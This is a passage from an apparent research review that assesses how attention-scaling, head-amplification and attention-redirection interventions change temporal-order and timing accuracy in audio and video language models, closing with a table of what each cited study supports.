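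Applying the scaling to all heads in all layers corrected about 20% of the models' original mistakes at the best settings. But random guessing would correct 25% of them, because each question has four options. Overall accuracy is more informative, and it fell in five of six combinations of model and task. Audio-Flamingo-3's accuracy at identifying which sound started first fell from 59.8% to 51.1%. Even at the highest correction rate for that task, the scaling would have corrected about 39 wrong answers and made about 85 correct ones wrong.

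Scaling the attention in one layer worked better, raising average accuracy across the two models from 55.9% to 59.1%. The researchers chose the layers by comparing results across the network, so some of this gain may be luck unless it also appears on new questions. Audio-Flamingo-3 improved most with more concentrated attention in layer 20, and DeSTA2.5-Audio with more even attention in layer 9.

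Kulkarni and colleagues argue that redistributing attention within the audio is more effective than just giving the audio more attention. Most of their evidence for this is the correction rates, so it is weaker than it looks. The single-layer gains do suggest that the distribution of attention affects some answers, but the researchers don't claim to have found the complete mechanism.

### Changing attention in video models

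In video models, information about the order of events may build up before the question begins. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that this information develops through attention between frames, collects in the final frame and then passes to the question.

In *CIRCUITPROBE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen the heads that combine frames. They selected heads whose attention to the video was substantial and spread over a long stretch of it, then amplified those heads' outputs in one group of layers at a time. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, number of frames and group of layers, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 8. The largest gain was 2.4 percentage points, in Qwen2.5-VL.

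The researchers predicted that later layers would matter most, and the results for Qwen2.5-VL agree. But in one of the other two models, amplifying the heads in the later layers lowered accuracy every time. A control that amplified random heads also supports the choice of heads in Qwen2.5-VL. With 16 frames, accuracy was 73.6% without amplification, 75.2% with the selected heads amplified and 73.2% with random heads amplified. The researchers report only one result for random heads in each setting, so it isn't clear how much the results vary between random sets.

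It is also unclear whether the gain reflects better judgment of order. The benchmark combines questions about the order of events with others about change over time, such as which way the camera moves, and the researchers report only overall accuracy. Earlier in the study, they reversed the frames of videos that Qwen2.5-VL had understood correctly. On questions about sequences of actions, the model still gave its original answer 77% of the time, so it may often answer without relying much on the order of the frames.

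Li and colleagues adjusted attention more directly. In their experiment, the model TimeChat had to state when an event happened in a video. They selected the heads that attend most to the video and moved those heads' attention towards the correct part of the video. Their main measure was a consistency score, which multiplies the accuracy of the stated time for the original question by its accuracy for a rephrased one.

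Although the adjustment gave the heads the location that the model was supposed to find, moving a fifth of the attention raised the score only from 65.4 to 66.0, and moving all of it lowered the score to 61.2. On a harder version of the task, the score rose from 33.1 to at most 34.7. These results are weak support for the researchers' view that poorly directed attention is a primary cause of inconsistent answers. They suggest that the rest of the model couldn't adapt to the change. Training the model to direct its attention more sharply raised the scores more, to 70.0 and 37.5, but training can also change other parts of the model.

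The random control was much more destructive than the targeted intervention it was meant to match. It reduced both scores to zero at only 15% strength, while the model still functioned under the targeted intervention at 100%. The comparison shows that the random change broke the model, but it provides little evidence about whether the targeted change worked for the proposed reason.

### What each study supports

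| Study | Intervention | Control | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Path patching, ablation and attention modulation | The decisive comparison is the same time words through other heads | The chosen heads affect answers about order, and adjusting their attention can improve them |
| *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* | Copying activations between recordings with opposite orders | The words "before or after" in the same question | Activations at event names carry information about order that the model uses |
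| Pink and colleagues | Removing or amplifying a time direction in one head | Every other head in the smaller model, and random directions | One head brings back a record of reading order that the model uses over long texts |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Removing induction heads | Random heads with lower induction scores | Induction heads help models continue a list in order |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Scaling attention to audio in one layer or all layers | The unchanged model, and a general increase in attention to audio | The distribution of attention affects some answers about timing |
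| Zhang and colleagues | Amplifying heads that combine video frames | Random heads in one model | Amplifying the selected heads helps one model on a general test of change over time |
| Li and colleagues | Directing attention to the correct part of a video | A random intervention that broke the model | Better-directed attention slightly improves consistency in some settings |
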